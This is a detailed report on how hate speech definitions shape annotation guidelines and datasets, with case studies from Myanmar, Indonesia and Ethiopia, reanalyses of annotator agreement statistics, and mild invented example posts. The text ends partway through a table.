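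**Dominance** concerns whether the targeted group holds power in its society. A definition can treat attacks on dominant groups like attacks on any other group, exclude them, or count only the worst, such as calls for violence. Annotators in one country may easily identify the dominant group, but a dataset that covers several countries would need a separate decision for each country.

The speaker can matter because people sometimes reclaim insults aimed at their own group, and because a remark about female engineers does more damage when it comes from the head of a technology company. Annotators often know nothing about the speaker, so Khurana and colleagues make this criterion optional.

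They treat the reference to the group as the only indispensable part. "They should lock you up!" is hostile but isn't hate speech, even if the person addressed belongs to a minority. Adding a slur for that minority would make it hate speech. The text, or the surrounding thread if annotators can see it, must contain a slur, a stereotype or a group characteristic that links the abuse to membership in the group.

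The last criterion is the **potential consequence**. Incitement to hatred or violence is standard, while discrimination and group insult are optional. Nobody has to prove that the consequence happened. Annotators still need a threshold, because "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence.

Applied to the UN's policy definition, Meta's policy and the two research definitions, the criteria give this comparison:

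| | Target groups | Dominant groups | Speaker | Reference to the group | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2019) | Open list | No distinction | Not considered | Attack, or pejorative or discriminatory language, because of who people are | None required |
| Meta (November 2026) | Closed list; partial cover for migrants | No distinction | Self-referential use allowed | Direct attack of a listed kind | None required for attacks on people; likely imminent harm for attacks on concepts |
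| Davidson and colleagues | Any "targeted group" | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Hatred, humiliation or insult |
| HateCheck | Closed list | Not specified | Not specified | Abuse of a group, or of members for belonging to it | Not specified |

### Five posts, four definitions

Five mild, invented posts show what these differences do to labels. The verdicts below follow the wording of each definition as closely as possible.

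| Post | UN | Meta | Davidson and colleagues | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Northland's soldiers are murderers." | Unclear: nationality or institution? | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes, if soldiers are a "targeted group" | No, unless it targets a nationality |
| "The northern faith is nonsense from start to finish." | No | No, unless imminent harm is likely | No | No |
| "Of course the mayor lies. Her people always do." (about her ethnicity) | Yes | Yes, Tier 2 | Yes | Yes |
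| "People of that caste are useless." | Yes | Yes, Tier 2 | Yes | Unclear: caste is not listed |
| "Deport every migrant." | Unclear: is the demand discriminatory? | No | Unclear: no open insult | Unclear: is the demand abuse? |

The post about the mayor is the only one that all four definitions clearly cover. Her being a politician makes no difference, because the post's second sentence turns a complaint about her into a claim about her ethnic group. Without that sentence, none of the definitions would cover the post.

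The platform rules and research definitions all treat the post about the northern faith the same way, but annotators may not follow them. Khurana and colleagues consider the hashtag #BanIslam clearly harmful to Muslims and of little use to public debate, even though it names a religion and not its followers. An annotator who thinks the same about a post against the northern faith will want to mark it as hate speech, whatever the definition says about people and concepts. A guideline should therefore give examples of posts that do and don't count as hate speech, using religions that local readers know.

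The definitions differ most on the call to deport migrants. Meta's policy fairly clearly does not count it as hate speech, because calls for exclusion fall under Tier 2, which does not protect migrants. A post saying "Deport every Northlander" would target national origin, which Tier 2 does cover, although the policy also leaves room for calls for exclusion in debates about immigration. Under the other three definitions, the answer depends on whether an annotator sees contempt in a demand that contains no insult. Two annotators with different politics could easily disagree without misreading the instructions.

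Caste insults matter most for teams outside Europe and North America. A model could pass every HateCheck test and still miss caste-based abuse, because the tests weren't designed to cover it.

### What 493 definitions have in common

Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) compared definitions on a much larger scale in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*. Their dataset, HateDefCon, contains 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures. They took laws from an online handbook and other definitions from research papers, the policies of nine technology companies, and Wikipedia and dictionaries in many languages. They machine-translated the Wikipedia and dictionary texts that were not in English.

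They then broke each definition into components under three headings: target, intent and act. In Meta's definition, for example, "ethnicity" would be a target component and "attack" an act component. Three annotators went through the whole collection and marked each component as present or absent.

| Source | Definitions | Five most common components |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 116 | Race, religion, hate, nationality, ethnicity |
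| Wikipedia | 49 | Religion, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability |
| Research papers | 29 | Gender, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, race |
| Dictionaries | 21 | Attack, gender, sexual orientation, religion, hate |
| Platforms | 278 | Disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race |

Gender appears in every row except the one for laws, which resembles the narrow list in Article 20(2) of the Covenant. A team that takes its definition from a research paper will therefore often label attacks on women or gay people as hate speech in countries whose hate speech laws don't mention either group.

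The 493 entries contain fewer distinct definitions than the total suggests, and much of their apparent worldwide agreement is repetition. More than half of them, 278, are the same few platform policies in different languages. Among the other sources, 17 of 30 research papers took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform, and Wikipedia articles often relied on the Cambridge Dictionary.

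The method also compares wording more than meaning. Annotators marked "harm" only where a form of that word appeared, to keep out personal interpretation, so a definition with "hurt" got a different component. As a result, two laws that ban the same conduct can look different, and a translator's choice of synonym can change the result. Even with this mechanical rule, the average kappa was only 0.64. Korre and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one annotator had overlooked a component, and they kept every component that anyone had marked. The score therefore measures attention to long texts and is weak evidence of how well people agree on what hate speech is.

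The most useful result for a low-resource language comes from one dataset of tweets in Levantine Arabic, which people speak in countries including Syria and Jordan. The research team that published it in 2019 cited a definition of hate speech from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. The definition covered any communication that disparages people for their race, colour, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality, religion or another characteristic. Korre and colleagues compared this definition with the legislation of three countries in the region.

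| | Targets | Other components |
|---|---|---|
| Definition cited for the dataset | Race, colour, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality, religion | Disparagement |
| Israel | Race, colour, ethnicity, religion | Humiliation, degradation, hostility, persecution |
| Jordan | Race, ethnicity, religion | Hatred, conflict, violence, terrorism |
| Syria | Race | None comparable |

A tweet insulting women would be hate speech under the borrowed definition but not under any of these laws. Flagging it would be a serious fault in software meant to find illegal posts. It might be an advantage in software meant to protect users, because a statute records only what a legislature chose to punish. The omission of women from Syrian law is poor evidence that Syrians find contempt for women acceptable. Korre and colleagues used legislation partly because it was the only source they could reliably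 link to a country. Other evidence of local norms would have to come from people who live there.

### Datasets with the same label

If definitions differ this much, two datasets with a "hate speech" label may contain different kinds of content. Fortuna, Soler and Wanner tested this in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (2020). They turned the words used in each category of several datasets into numerical vectors and measured how close the categories were. They concluded that the datasets "provide their own flavor of hate speech". This method also picks up differences in topic, so two datasets built on identical definitions would still look different if one contained posts about immigration and the other posts about football.

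Khurana and colleagues compared the definitions and instructions of 20 English datasets. Eighteen named their target groups, but only four limited these to groups without power, and only six said what kind of reference to the group a post must contain. None took the speaker into account. For most of these criteria, someone combining two datasets can't tell from the documentation whether they match.

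Datasets can conflict because of careless labelling as well as different definitions. In one widely used collection, researchers found identical retweets with different labels. *Harmful Language Datasets* (2023), on which Korre also worked, had people relabel existing posts under alternative definitions, and agreement remained inconsistent. A team that finds two datasets in conflict should check for both causes.

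Teams can sometimes adapt an existing dataset to a new definition instead of building another. Khurana and colleagues suggest annotating only the posts already labelled as hate speech, checking each for the missing criterion, such as whether the target is a dominant group. Hateful posts are usually a small share of a dataset, so this saves a great deal of reading. It works only when the new definition is narrower than the old one. A team that wanted to add caste to a definition that left it out would have to go back to the posts labelled harmless, because the caste insults would be among them.

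## Myanmar, 2020: a guideline reviewed by local lawyers

In 2017 an operation by Myanmar's security forces drove at least 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported the following year that hate speech and disinformation on Facebook had contributed to the violence. Facebook had grown quickly in Myanmar, partly because people could use a free version without a data plan. Nkemelu and colleagues write that the company ignored several warnings from local groups about posts urging Buddhists and Muslims to arm themselves against each other.

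Consultants Facebook hired in 2018 to assess its record cautioned that the company's link to the abuses "should not be overestimated", because the state bore ultimate responsibility. But they also expected the November 2020 general election to be a flashpoint for hate speech and incitement, according to Coconuts' *Facebook must act to stop incitement ahead of 2020 Myanmar poll*. In the months before the election, Nkemelu and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States set out to build a detector for hate speech in Burmese.

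The guideline could not take its definition from Myanmar's statutes. The government had drafted hate speech bills in 2016 and 2017 that relied heavily on censorship and criminal penalties, and ARTICLE 19's *Myanmar Briefing Paper* (2020) shows that legislation was still under consideration in February 2020. A lawyer from the Mandalay region told Radio Free Asia about writing to the president to recommend an official definition.

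Nkemelu and colleagues wrote that Myanmar had not adopted a national definition of hate speech. No legislation defined it, but the government had a working definition by then. In *Directive No. 3/2020* (2020), Myanmar's Office of the President told ministries and regional governments on 20 April to denounce and prevent hate speech, which it defined as communications that "denigrate or express animosity towards" people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or "other identity factor". The directive set no penalties. Its definition is close to the UN's and also ends with an open category, so annotators using it would have faced much the same uncertainty.

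### Eight annotators in a four-step process

The team planned four steps:

1. Find local partners, agree the scope of the project with them and recruit paid volunteers.
2. Fit the definition and the annotation guideline to Myanmar with the help of legal experts.
3. Label posts and train classifiers on them.
4. Have local people check the classifiers, then return to step 3.

The project's main partners were the Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, and the New Myanmar Foundation. The local partners advertised on popular Facebook pages about social and political issues, interviewed the first 12 people who replied and recruited eight, five women and three men. All were native Burmese speakers living in Myanmar. Nkemelu and colleagues call them context experts, meaning people who know a society from living in it. The project paid them and gave each a laptop and an internet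 connection. A project manager with expert knowledge of Myanmar politics trained them in Burmese, on a 90-minute video call because of COVID-19.

Besides labelling posts, these eight people helped to write the annotation procedure, removed unsuitable search terms, chose Facebook pages to search and later examined the classifier's mistakes. Nkemelu and colleagues do not report the annotators' ethnicity or religion, which is a serious gap in a study prompted by violence against a Muslim minority. If all eight came from the Buddhist majority, they could agree with each other and still miss insults that a Muslim reader would recognise.

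### The definition and the lawyers' comments

The team took its description of hateful conduct from the UN's policy definition and its protected characteristics from Facebook's list. Under the resulting guideline, a post had to dehumanise or demean its target because of a protected characteristic to count as hate speech. The target could be one person or a group, and the hatred could be explicit or implied. Annotators had a link to each original post so they could check its context.

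The guideline gave "The Burmese military is corrupt!" as its example of a post that is not hate speech. The post attacks the military's integrity, but soldiers are not a protected group. For the same reason, the guideline excluded attacks on government policy and defamation that did not involve a protected characteristic. The exclusion was especially important in Myanmar, where the army had ruled for almost 50 years after its 1962 coup and still appointed a quarter of parliament in 2020. If annotators had labeled hostility to the army as hate speech, their labels would have trained the classifier to flag ordinary political opposition.

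Other Burmese posts about institutions are harder to judge. In 2021 Facebook removed a post that used profanity with the Burmese word for "Chinese", and all four reviewers agreed that it broke the hate speech rules. The Oversight Board overturned the removal. Burmese uses the same word for China and for Chinese people, and the Board concluded from the rest of the post that the user was attacking the Chinese state.

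Nkemelu and colleagues sent their draft guideline to a team of legal experts in Yangon, Myanmar's largest city. They don't name the lawyers, though they thank an organisation called Koe Koe Tech for reviewing an early version. The lawyers made three main comments.

| Comment | What the team did |
|---|---|
| List every protected characteristic, because a few examples leave too much to the annotator's judgement | Changed the guideline |
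| Explain how to treat posts about political office holders: attacks on their protected characteristics count, but attacks on their decisions or ideology do not | Changed the guideline |
| Acknowledge in the training that "attack" and "demeaning" are uncertain, especially where hatred is only implied, because much depends on how the recipient takes the post | Relied on the annotators' competence |

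A complete list removes the uncertainty created by the UN's "other identity factor". It also made it easier for this study's annotators to record which characteristic each hateful post attacked. But abuse on any unlisted ground is then harmless by definition.

The list also does not specify who falls under each heading. Myanmar did not recognise the Rohingya as one of its ethnic groups, and many people there regarded them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. Facebook's list included ethnicity and national origin but not immigration status. An annotator who accepted the official view might therefore read "send the illegals back" as a comment on legal status, while another would see an attack on an ethnic group. The example of the traders from across the river has the same problem, and a guideline can solve it only by naming the groups it covers.

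The advice on office holders is easier to apply. It leads to the same verdict as for the post about the mayor, which was hateful only because of the remark about her ethnic group. Without this rule, some annotators might have decided that no attack on a politician was hateful, and others that any fierce attack was.

The comment about uncertainty was the hardest to act on, because no wording can settle in advance how every reader will take an implied insult. Annotators could answer only yes or no, but the team could have recorded their uncertainty, for instance by letting them mark a post as unclear.

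Neither of the team's changes, a closed list and protection for political criticism, is specific to Myanmar. A lawyer in Berlin or Nairobi could have suggested either one, and none of the reported comments refers to a Myanmar statute. Most of the local knowledge in the dataset came from the eight annotators.

### From 43,996 posts to about 225

To find posts, the team began with 128 Burmese terms from Hatebase, an online collection of hateful words in many languages. Three of the annotators removed 56 that depended too much on context and would have brought in many harmless posts. The team added 88 terms from a list that Phandeeyar, a technology organisation in Myanmar, had compiled while tracking hate speech about COVID-19. Two terms appeared on both lists, which left 158.

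The researchers then searched public Facebook pages and groups with CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking posts. They found 43,996 posts from October 2018 to June 2020 that contained at least one of the terms. Most were duplicates, because CrowdTangle delivered the same post again whenever its count of likes and shares changed. After removing these, along with bare links and posts of fewer than three syllables, the researchers had 5,646 posts to label. They shuffled the posts so that annotators wouldn't read several from one page in a row and judge them all alike.

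The annotators labelled about 225 posts as hate speech, slightly less than 4%, even though every post contained a listed term. Because the team chose posts by keyword, the dataset can't show how much hate speech there was on these pages.

The team published the guideline and the search terms, but CrowdTangle's terms of use did not allow it to share the posts. Other researchers can reuse the method, but they can't relabel the same posts to see whether their labels would match.

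### Labelling in pairs

Nkemelu and colleagues doubted that one training session was enough, so they had the eight annotators work in four fixed pairs. On each of four days, both members of a pair separately labelled the same 100 posts. They then discussed their disagreements on a call with the training facilitator, who also went over the results in case both were making the same mistake. After the fourth day, the team divided the remaining posts among the annotators, who labelled them alone. Each of the first 1,600 posts was therefore labelled by two people, while the other 4,046 or so, 72% of the dataset, were labelled by only one.

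Average agreement within the pairs rose from 68.75% in the first round to 93% in the fourth. Nkemelu and colleagues reported percentages instead of kappa, citing the prevalence effect, the lack of an accepted threshold for a good kappa, and the fact that most hate speech studies report a very low score or none. They knew that percentages include agreement reached by guessing, but they expected the training and feedback calls to limit this.

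However, chance agreement also rises when annotators rarely answer yes, and these annotators came to answer yes far less often. In the first round, 286 of their 800 labels (about 36%) were "hate speech". That fell to 48 (6%) in the second round and was 43 (about 5%) in the fourth. The team had shuffled the posts, so the batches should have been similar. The annotators had probably become stricter about what counted as hate speech, and most of that change came right after the first feedback calls.

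Nkemelu and colleagues did not calculate kappa, but they published each annotator's totals, which are enough for an estimate. In the first round, the members of one pair answered yes to 60 and 76 of their 100 posts. Their chance agreement was therefore (0.60 × 0.76) + (0.40 × 0.24) = 0.55. The same calculation for all four pairs gives these averages:

| | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
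| Labels that were "hate speech" | 36% | 5% |
| Observed agreement | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Chance agreement | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Estimated kappa | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Posts that both members of a pair called hateful, out of 400 | About 80 | About 7 |
| Such posts expected by chance | About 61 | About 1 |
| Posts that only one member called hateful | About 125 | About 28 |

Observed agreement rose by 24 percentage points, but chance agreement rose by 31, so kappa barely changed. The kappa estimate is rough. One annotator's totals for the fourth round add up to 102 instead of 100, so the final kappa is either 0.31 or 0.28, depending on which number is the misprint. Rounding in the 93% figure alone could put it anywhere between about 0.26 and 0.36.

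In the fourth and final round, one member of a pair called two posts hateful and the other called none. They agreed on 98% of the posts, but their kappa was exactly 0. The same pair also had a kappa of 0 in the second round, when one member answered yes 13 times and the other never did.

Kappa may be too harsh here, for the reasons Nkemelu and colleagues gave. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by rare labels, rises from about 0.50 to 0.92 on the same totals. The annotators had clearly learned to agree that most posts were harmless, which raises AC1, but there is much less evidence that they had learned to pick out the same hateful posts. In the fourth round, at least one member of a pair marked about 35 posts as hateful, and both members marked only about 7 of them. That is more than the one match expected by chance, but it is a very small number on which to judge the whole dataset.

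Because the pairs were fixed and each received different posts, the team also never tested whether people in different pairs applied the same standard. In the fourth round, one annotator labelled 12 of 100 posts hateful and another labelled none. If these two had continued at the same rates when they worked alone, with about 506 posts each, the first would have found about 60 hateful posts and the second none. Some of that gap could be chance, since each had seen only 100 posts. The team could have checked by giving all eight annotators the same batch, with plenty of hateful posts in it.

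### What the lawyers' review can explain

The study can't show that the legal review made the labels more reliable, because all the annotators worked from the revised guideline and no group used the draft for comparison. Agreement rose during four rounds in which the annotators had repeated feedback calls but, as far as Nkemelu and colleagues report, no new instructions, so the calls are the more likely cause.

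The first round is the best evidence of what the guideline achieved before any feedback, and it shows that better wording was not enough to give the annotators a common standard. After the 90-minute training, two annotators used the guideline, with the lawyers' changes, to label the same 100 posts. One labelled 59 posts hateful and the other 13, so they can have agreed on at most 54.

The review probably improves the validity of the labels, even if it doesn't change how often annotators agree. The lawyers found two places where the draft could have led annotators to label the wrong things, before anyone had labelled a post. Testing this benefit would take an experiment like the one by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, with annotators randomly assigned to the draft or the revised guideline. The posts should include many about politicians and many attacks on unlisted characteristics, because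 annotators would probably label most other posts the same way under both versions.

### The detector

Nkemelu and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier that were already old-fashioned in 2022, so that groups without access to large language models could repeat the work. The best was fastText, a fast, simple text classifier, with an F1 score of 0.69. Oversampling, which repeats examples of the rare label to better balance the two labels, raised the score to 0.92.

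Nkemelu and colleagues do not say whether they oversampled before or after setting aside the test posts. If they oversampled first, copies of the same hateful post could have ended up in both the training and the test data, and the classifier would have scored well by recognising posts it had already seen. The 0.69 is therefore the safer figure. Another classifier, a support vector machine, scored 0.48 for precision, 0.50 for recall and 0.49 for F1 without oversampling. When 4% of posts are hateful, a program that marks every post as harmless gets the same scores, averaged over the two labels.

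In a more informative check, the annotators labelled a sample of new Facebook posts and compared their labels with those of the best classifier. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts that contained listed terms and missed hateful posts that contained none of the typical ones. The team gives no error rates, but these are the errors one would expect from training data collected with a word list.

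In the doctoral dissertation *Tackling Online Threats to Democracy with AI in High-Stakes Low-Resource Contexts*, Nkemelu (2025) later concluded that the Burmese labelling had produced too little usable data despite a great deal of effort, and proposed generating more examples by machine. Nkemelu also evaluated a detector that social media monitors used during the 2020 election. After it was introduced, a significantly larger share of the posts they flagged were hateful posts that someone could act on. A detector can help in this way even if it misclassifies many posts, because monitors read the posts before acting on them.

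The Carter Center's *Preliminary Statement* (2020) reported substantial amounts of election disinformation on public Facebook pages, much of it containing hate speech against ethnic and religious minorities. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had lost the right to vote before the 2015 election.

### Later Burmese datasets and the coup

Other teams have since labelled Burmese posts, but they have not settled on one definition. The example about the military shows how much the definitions differ.

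Htet (2024) published *burmese-hate-speech-small*, a dataset that students at a technological university in Myanmar helped to collect. Its definition of hate speech covers toxic attacks on individuals or groups, "especially" for any of 17 characteristics, including "moral deficiency", and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. Htet warns that some of the data are merely rude and don't fit the definition.

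*BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, reuses 400 posts, half of them hateful, from a 2024 dataset called myHateSpeech. Its instructions to models define hate speech as toxicity or attacks "directly targeting someone" and mention no protected characteristics.

| Definition | Protected characteristics | "The Burmese military is corrupt!" |
|---|---|---|
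| President's Office, 2020 | Open list | Unclear: is the army an identity? |
| Nkemelu and colleagues | Closed list | Not hate speech |
| Htet | Open list, including "moral deficiency" | Arguably hate speech |
| Aung and colleagues | None mentioned | Unclear: is the army "someone"? |

The 2020 guideline is the only one of the four that clearly protects this criticism, partly because the lawyers insisted on a complete list. It would also treat a purely personal insult as harmless, whereas the BURMESE-SAN instructions would classify it as hate speech. A model that applied the 2020 guideline correctly could therefore be marked wrong on the newer test.

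Aung and colleagues report a kappa of 0.985 between the labels before and after a check by native speakers, mostly university students aged 18 to 25. The team had already removed ambiguous posts, and the checkers kept the existing labels wherever they could, changing 3 out of 400. The kappa is far higher than any agreement score in the 2020 study, but it measures something different and does not show that two people working independently would have chosen the same labels.

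*Enhancing Hate Speech Classification in Myanmar Language through Lexicon-Based Filtering* (2024) describes another corpus of Facebook posts, on which the best classifier was 77.1% accurate. That figure can't be compared with the 2020 scores without knowing what share of the posts were hateful. On the 2020 dataset, a program that labelled everything as not hateful would have been 96% accurate.

Civil society groups monitored hate speech in Myanmar extensively between 2015 and 2020. The military seized power in February 2021, three months after the election. Human Rights Myanmar, which helped revive the monitoring, reports that many organisations closed or changed their priorities after the coup and that funding declined. Nkemelu and colleagues' process depends on such groups to recruit annotators, and on people who can safely discuss political posts on a video call.

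Hate speech has also spread beyond the platform that the 2020 dataset covers. The Burma Human Rights Network recorded 87 hateful posts by the military's supporters in January 2025, including 63 on Telegram, 16 on TikTok and 8 on Facebook, though it monitored more Telegram channels than Facebook accounts and groups. Human Rights Myanmar monitored the same three platforms from August 2025 to July 2026 and identified 612 posts, 232 of them on Facebook. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya.

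Human Rights Myanmar counted a post as hate speech only if international law would probably allow or require a state to restrict it. It judged this by the Rabat factors rather than a platform's definition, and gave particular weight to conditions in Myanmar. Even at this high threshold, explicit incitement to imminent physical harm was extremely rare on Facebook, so a guideline limited to calls for violence would have missed nearly all of the posts. Slurs and mockery of people's identity were the most common, followed by claims that a whole group was criminal, and almost two-thirds of the posts combined several kinds of abuse.

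These posts can't replace the unpublished dataset from 2020. Human Rights Myanmar does not reproduce them in its report because even an anonymised screenshot could identify the person who wrote the post, which in Myanmar can lead to arbitrary arrest or violence.

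## Indonesia and Ethiopia: definitions taken from the police and from statute

Nkemelu and colleagues had no Burmese statute to work from, so they adapted the UN's definition. Two computer scientists working on Indonesian instead asked the national police what counts as hate speech, and a London-based team working on four languages used in Ethiopia copied the definition in that country's hate speech law. Both choices make sense if police or courts will use the software, but they give the government some control over which posts a classifier learns to flag, including posts about the government.

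### Hate speech ranked by police priority

Indonesian has few hate speech datasets for such a widely spoken language. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed datasets in eight major languages and obtained 29 in English but only three in Indonesian, half of the Indonesian datasets they had identified. With so few available, the definition behind one public dataset can influence much later work.

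Ibrohim and Budi (2019), in *Multi-label Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection in Indonesian Twitter*, built a public dataset to help the authorities decide which hate speech to deal with first. They started from a 2015 handbook by Komnas HAM, Indonesia's national human rights commission, which describes hate speech as speech containing hatred of a person or group because of something inherent to them. This is close to the UN's "who they are". Ibrohim and Budi then held a focus group with staff of the national police's cybercrime directorate to get what they call a "valid" definition. A linguist helped them prepare a guideline that lay annotators could follow and a set of tweets with agreed answers, which they used to test whether annotators had understood the guideline.

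The police discussions produced five categories of hate speech:

| Category | What it covers | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Religion or creed | A religion, a religious organisation or a particular belief | 793 |
| Race or ethnicity | Physical features such as skin colour, or shared citizenship or culture | 566 |
| Physical traits or disability | Appearance and disability, including words such as "blind" used only as curses | 323 |
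| Gender or sexual orientation | Gender, sexual orientation and curses that degrade a gender | 306 |
| Other invective or slander | Swearing, ridicule, slander or incitement unrelated to the other four | 3,740 |

A tweet can belong to several of the first four categories, but the fifth, which contains 67% of the 5,561 hateful tweets, is only for tweets that belong to none of them. "The mayor is a crook" would therefore count as hate speech, although it has nothing to do with the mayor's religion, ethnicity or gender. Khurana and colleagues consider a reference to a group the only indispensable part of a definition, but this guideline doesn't require one.

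Of the hateful tweets in this dataset, 3,575 attack an individual and 1,986 attack a group. The groups can include political camps, fan clubs and hobby communities. Attacks on individuals can still concern a group trait, but a classifier trained on this dataset also learns from thousands of tweets that are merely rude or slanderous.

Annotators also gave each hateful tweet one of three levels, which rank cases by how urgently the police should act:

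| Level | Target | Incitement to open conflict? | Reason for the ranking | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Individual | No | A personal matter, with low priority if the target doesn't report it | 3,383 |
| Moderate | Group | No | Any conflict will probably stay on social media | 1,705 |
| Strong | Individual or group | Yes | Could lead to widespread or physical conflict | 473 |

After the annotator decides whether the target is an individual or a group, the level depends only on whether the tweet incites open conflict. If the annotators followed these rules exactly, 192 of the strong tweets targeted individuals and 281 targeted groups. The levels don't measure how degrading a tweet is, so mild mockery of a fan club is rated moderate and a vicious racist attack on one person only weak. Calling the traders from across the river parasites would be moderate. Telling them to go back where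 they came from would make the post strong only if the annotator thought it incited open conflict.

### Thirty annotators and the tweets they agreed on

Ibrohim and Budi chose their annotators carefully and described them in far more detail than Nkemelu and colleagues did. The 14 men and 16 women came from at least 11 ethnic groups. Half were Muslim, and the rest were Catholics, other Christians, Hindus and Buddhists. None belonged to a political party, which mattered because many of the tweets were about politics. They were less varied in age, with 25 of the 30 between 20 and 24.

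In the first phase, three annotators read each of 16,500 tweets, and Ibrohim and Budi kept only the tweets on which all three agreed. That left 11,292 tweets, or 68.44%, of which 5,105 were labelled hate speech. Ibrohim and Budi described this as a good level of agreement and cited a guide to kappa, but 68.44% is the share of unanimous tweets and, unlike kappa, isn't corrected for agreement by chance.

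The figure allows a rough estimate of Fleiss' kappa. With a yes-or-no label, each of the other 5,208 tweets must have split the annotators two to one, which counts as one-third agreement. Observed agreement is then 0.684 + (0.316 × 1/3) = 0.79. Nearly half of the unanimous tweets were hateful, so chance agreement is about 0.50 and kappa is about 0.58. The real kappa for hate speech could be different, because this estimate assumes a single question, while annotators judged both hate speech and abusive language, and some tweets already had hate speech labels from earlier datasets.

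For the tweets with inherited labels, Ibrohim and Budi kept the earlier decisions on hate speech and asked annotators to judge only whether the tweets were abusive. Some of the hate speech labels therefore follow other researchers' definitions rather than the guideline based on the police discussions.

Discarding the disputed tweets makes the task look more clear-cut than it is, and here it also loses some of the benefit of having diverse annotators. The discarded third may include tweets in which one annotator recognised an attack on their own religion or ethnic group and the other two did not.

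Ibrohim and Budi trained and tested their classifiers on the remaining tweets and some they had already labelled in 2018, so their accuracy scores don't cover the disputed tweets. The best classifier reached 77.36% accuracy when it had to identify hate speech and abusive language, and 66.12% when it also had to predict target, category and level. Its most common mistake was to omit a correct label.

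In the second phase, Ibrohim and Budi had the three annotators they considered best label the target, category and level of 5,700 hateful tweets, and accepted any label that at least two of them chose. They removed 139 tweets that had no majority for category or level, and described the remaining 97.56% as almost perfect agreement. But three people choosing at random among three levels would produce a majority 78% of the time, and with only two options for the target, they would always produce one. The 97.56% is therefore very weak evidence that the annotators shared a standard.

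### Indonesian law before and after 2025

The guideline was broader than Indonesia's hate speech law. The main provision on online hate speech was Article 28(2) of the 2008 Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law). When Ibrohim and Budi did their work, it concerned hatred based on ethnicity, religion, race and relations between groups. Defamation came under a different article. The police directorate investigated both kinds of online offence, which may explain why its staff put slander and hate speech under one heading.

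Parliament rewrote the article in the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024). The new text prohibits distributing material that incites, invites or influences others so that they feel hatred or hostility towards an individual or group. It lists nine grounds: race, nationality, ethnicity, skin colour, religion, belief, sex, mental disability and physical disability. It omits sexual orientation, which the human rights commission's handbook and the police guideline both include.

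Indonesia's Constitutional Court narrowed the article much further on 29 April 2025, according to its *Summary of Decision for Case Number 105/PUU-XXII/2024*. Daniel Frits Maurits Tangkilisan, an environmental activist, had challenged both Article 28(2) and the defamation article. The Jakarta Post's *Constitutional Court upholds freedom of expression* (2025) reports that a district court had convicted him over a video criticising fishponds on the Karimunjawa islands, and that a higher court later overturned the verdict. Human Rights Monitor's *Constitutional Court Ruling on ITE Law* gives the original sentence as seven months in prison.

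The Constitutional Court's main concern was that the crime depended on other people's feelings. If a satirical or neutral post made a third party hate someone, prosecutors could charge the person who wrote it, or even someone who had only reposted it. The Court cited Article 20(2) of the International Covenant and the Rabat Plan of Action, and limited the offence to material that meets all of these conditions:

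- It spreads hatred towards "certain identities".
- The person distributes it intentionally and in public.
- It creates "a real risk of discrimination, hostility, or violence".

The Court kept the requirement that a person act "without right" because it protects journalists, law enforcement officers and academic researchers who have a legitimate reason to pass on hateful material. A team that compiles a hate speech dataset benefits from this protection.

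In the same ruling, the Court held that only individuals, not government agencies, companies or professions, can be victims of online defamation. The accusation must also concern an act that damages the person's reputation, so swearing at someone isn't enough. APSN (2025) reported that a separate ruling on the same day redefined public "unrest" in cases about false news.

These changes leave much of the 2019 dataset outside the offences that the Court reviewed. The strong level is probably the closest match to the Court's test for hate speech, but it accounts for only 8.5% of the hateful tweets, and some of those may not concern a protected identity. A plain insult to an individual, which counts as weak hate speech under the guideline, now falls outside both articles, but a classifier trained on these labels would still flag it.

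The law changed again on 2 January 2026, when Indonesia's new Criminal Code took effect. According to *UU ITE 2026*, an explainer from the Indonesian university Unesa, Article 243 of the code replaces Article 28(2) and requires proof of incitement. It is less clear whether judges will also apply the Constitutional Court's real-risk test. The legal scholar Simon Butt explains in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Disobedience by Statute* (2026) that lawyers disagree about whether a new code inherits the Court's interpretation of an older law.

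### Ethiopia's law as an annotation guideline

Ethiopia's parliament passed its law on hate speech and disinformation in February 2020, with 23 votes against (ENA, *House Approves Hate Speech, Disinformation Proclamation, Other 7 Bills*, 2020). According to the legal scholar Adem Kassie Abebe in *Understanding Ethiopia's Hate Speech Law, Protecting Freedom of Expression*, the law came amid deadly clashes between ethnic groups, which the government was quick to link to viral speech and disinformation.

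Ethiopia's law is Proclamation 1185/2020, the *Hate Speech and Disinformation Prevention and Suppression Proclamation* (2020), published in the Federal Negarit Gazette. It defines hate speech as speech that "deliberately promotes hatred, discrimination or attack" against a person or identifiable group, based on ethnicity, religion, race, gender or disability. The Amharic text, printed alongside the English, uses a verb closer to "incites" than to "promotes", which could matter to an annotator deciding whether an insult counts as hate speech.

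The proclamation exempts academic study, news reports, political critique, artistic work and religious teaching. Liking or tagging a post does not count as spreading it. The basic penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 100,000 birr. The maximum prison term rises to three years if the account has more than 5,000 followers. If the speech results in an attack, the sentence is one to five years. Social media companies must remove hate speech within 24 hours of being notified.

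In *Resources for Annotating Hate Speech in Social Media Platforms Used in Ethiopia*, Ibrahim, Mulford and colleagues (2024) used this definition to label posts in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna and English. The team worked at the Centre for Information Resilience, a London organisation, with funding from the British government. It kept the law's five characteristics as its target labels. In a footnote, it added sexual identity, which the law doesn't mention, to the gender label to capture hatred based on sexual orientation.

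Annotators marked the words in each hateful post that showed three things:

| What annotators marked | Labels |
|---|---|
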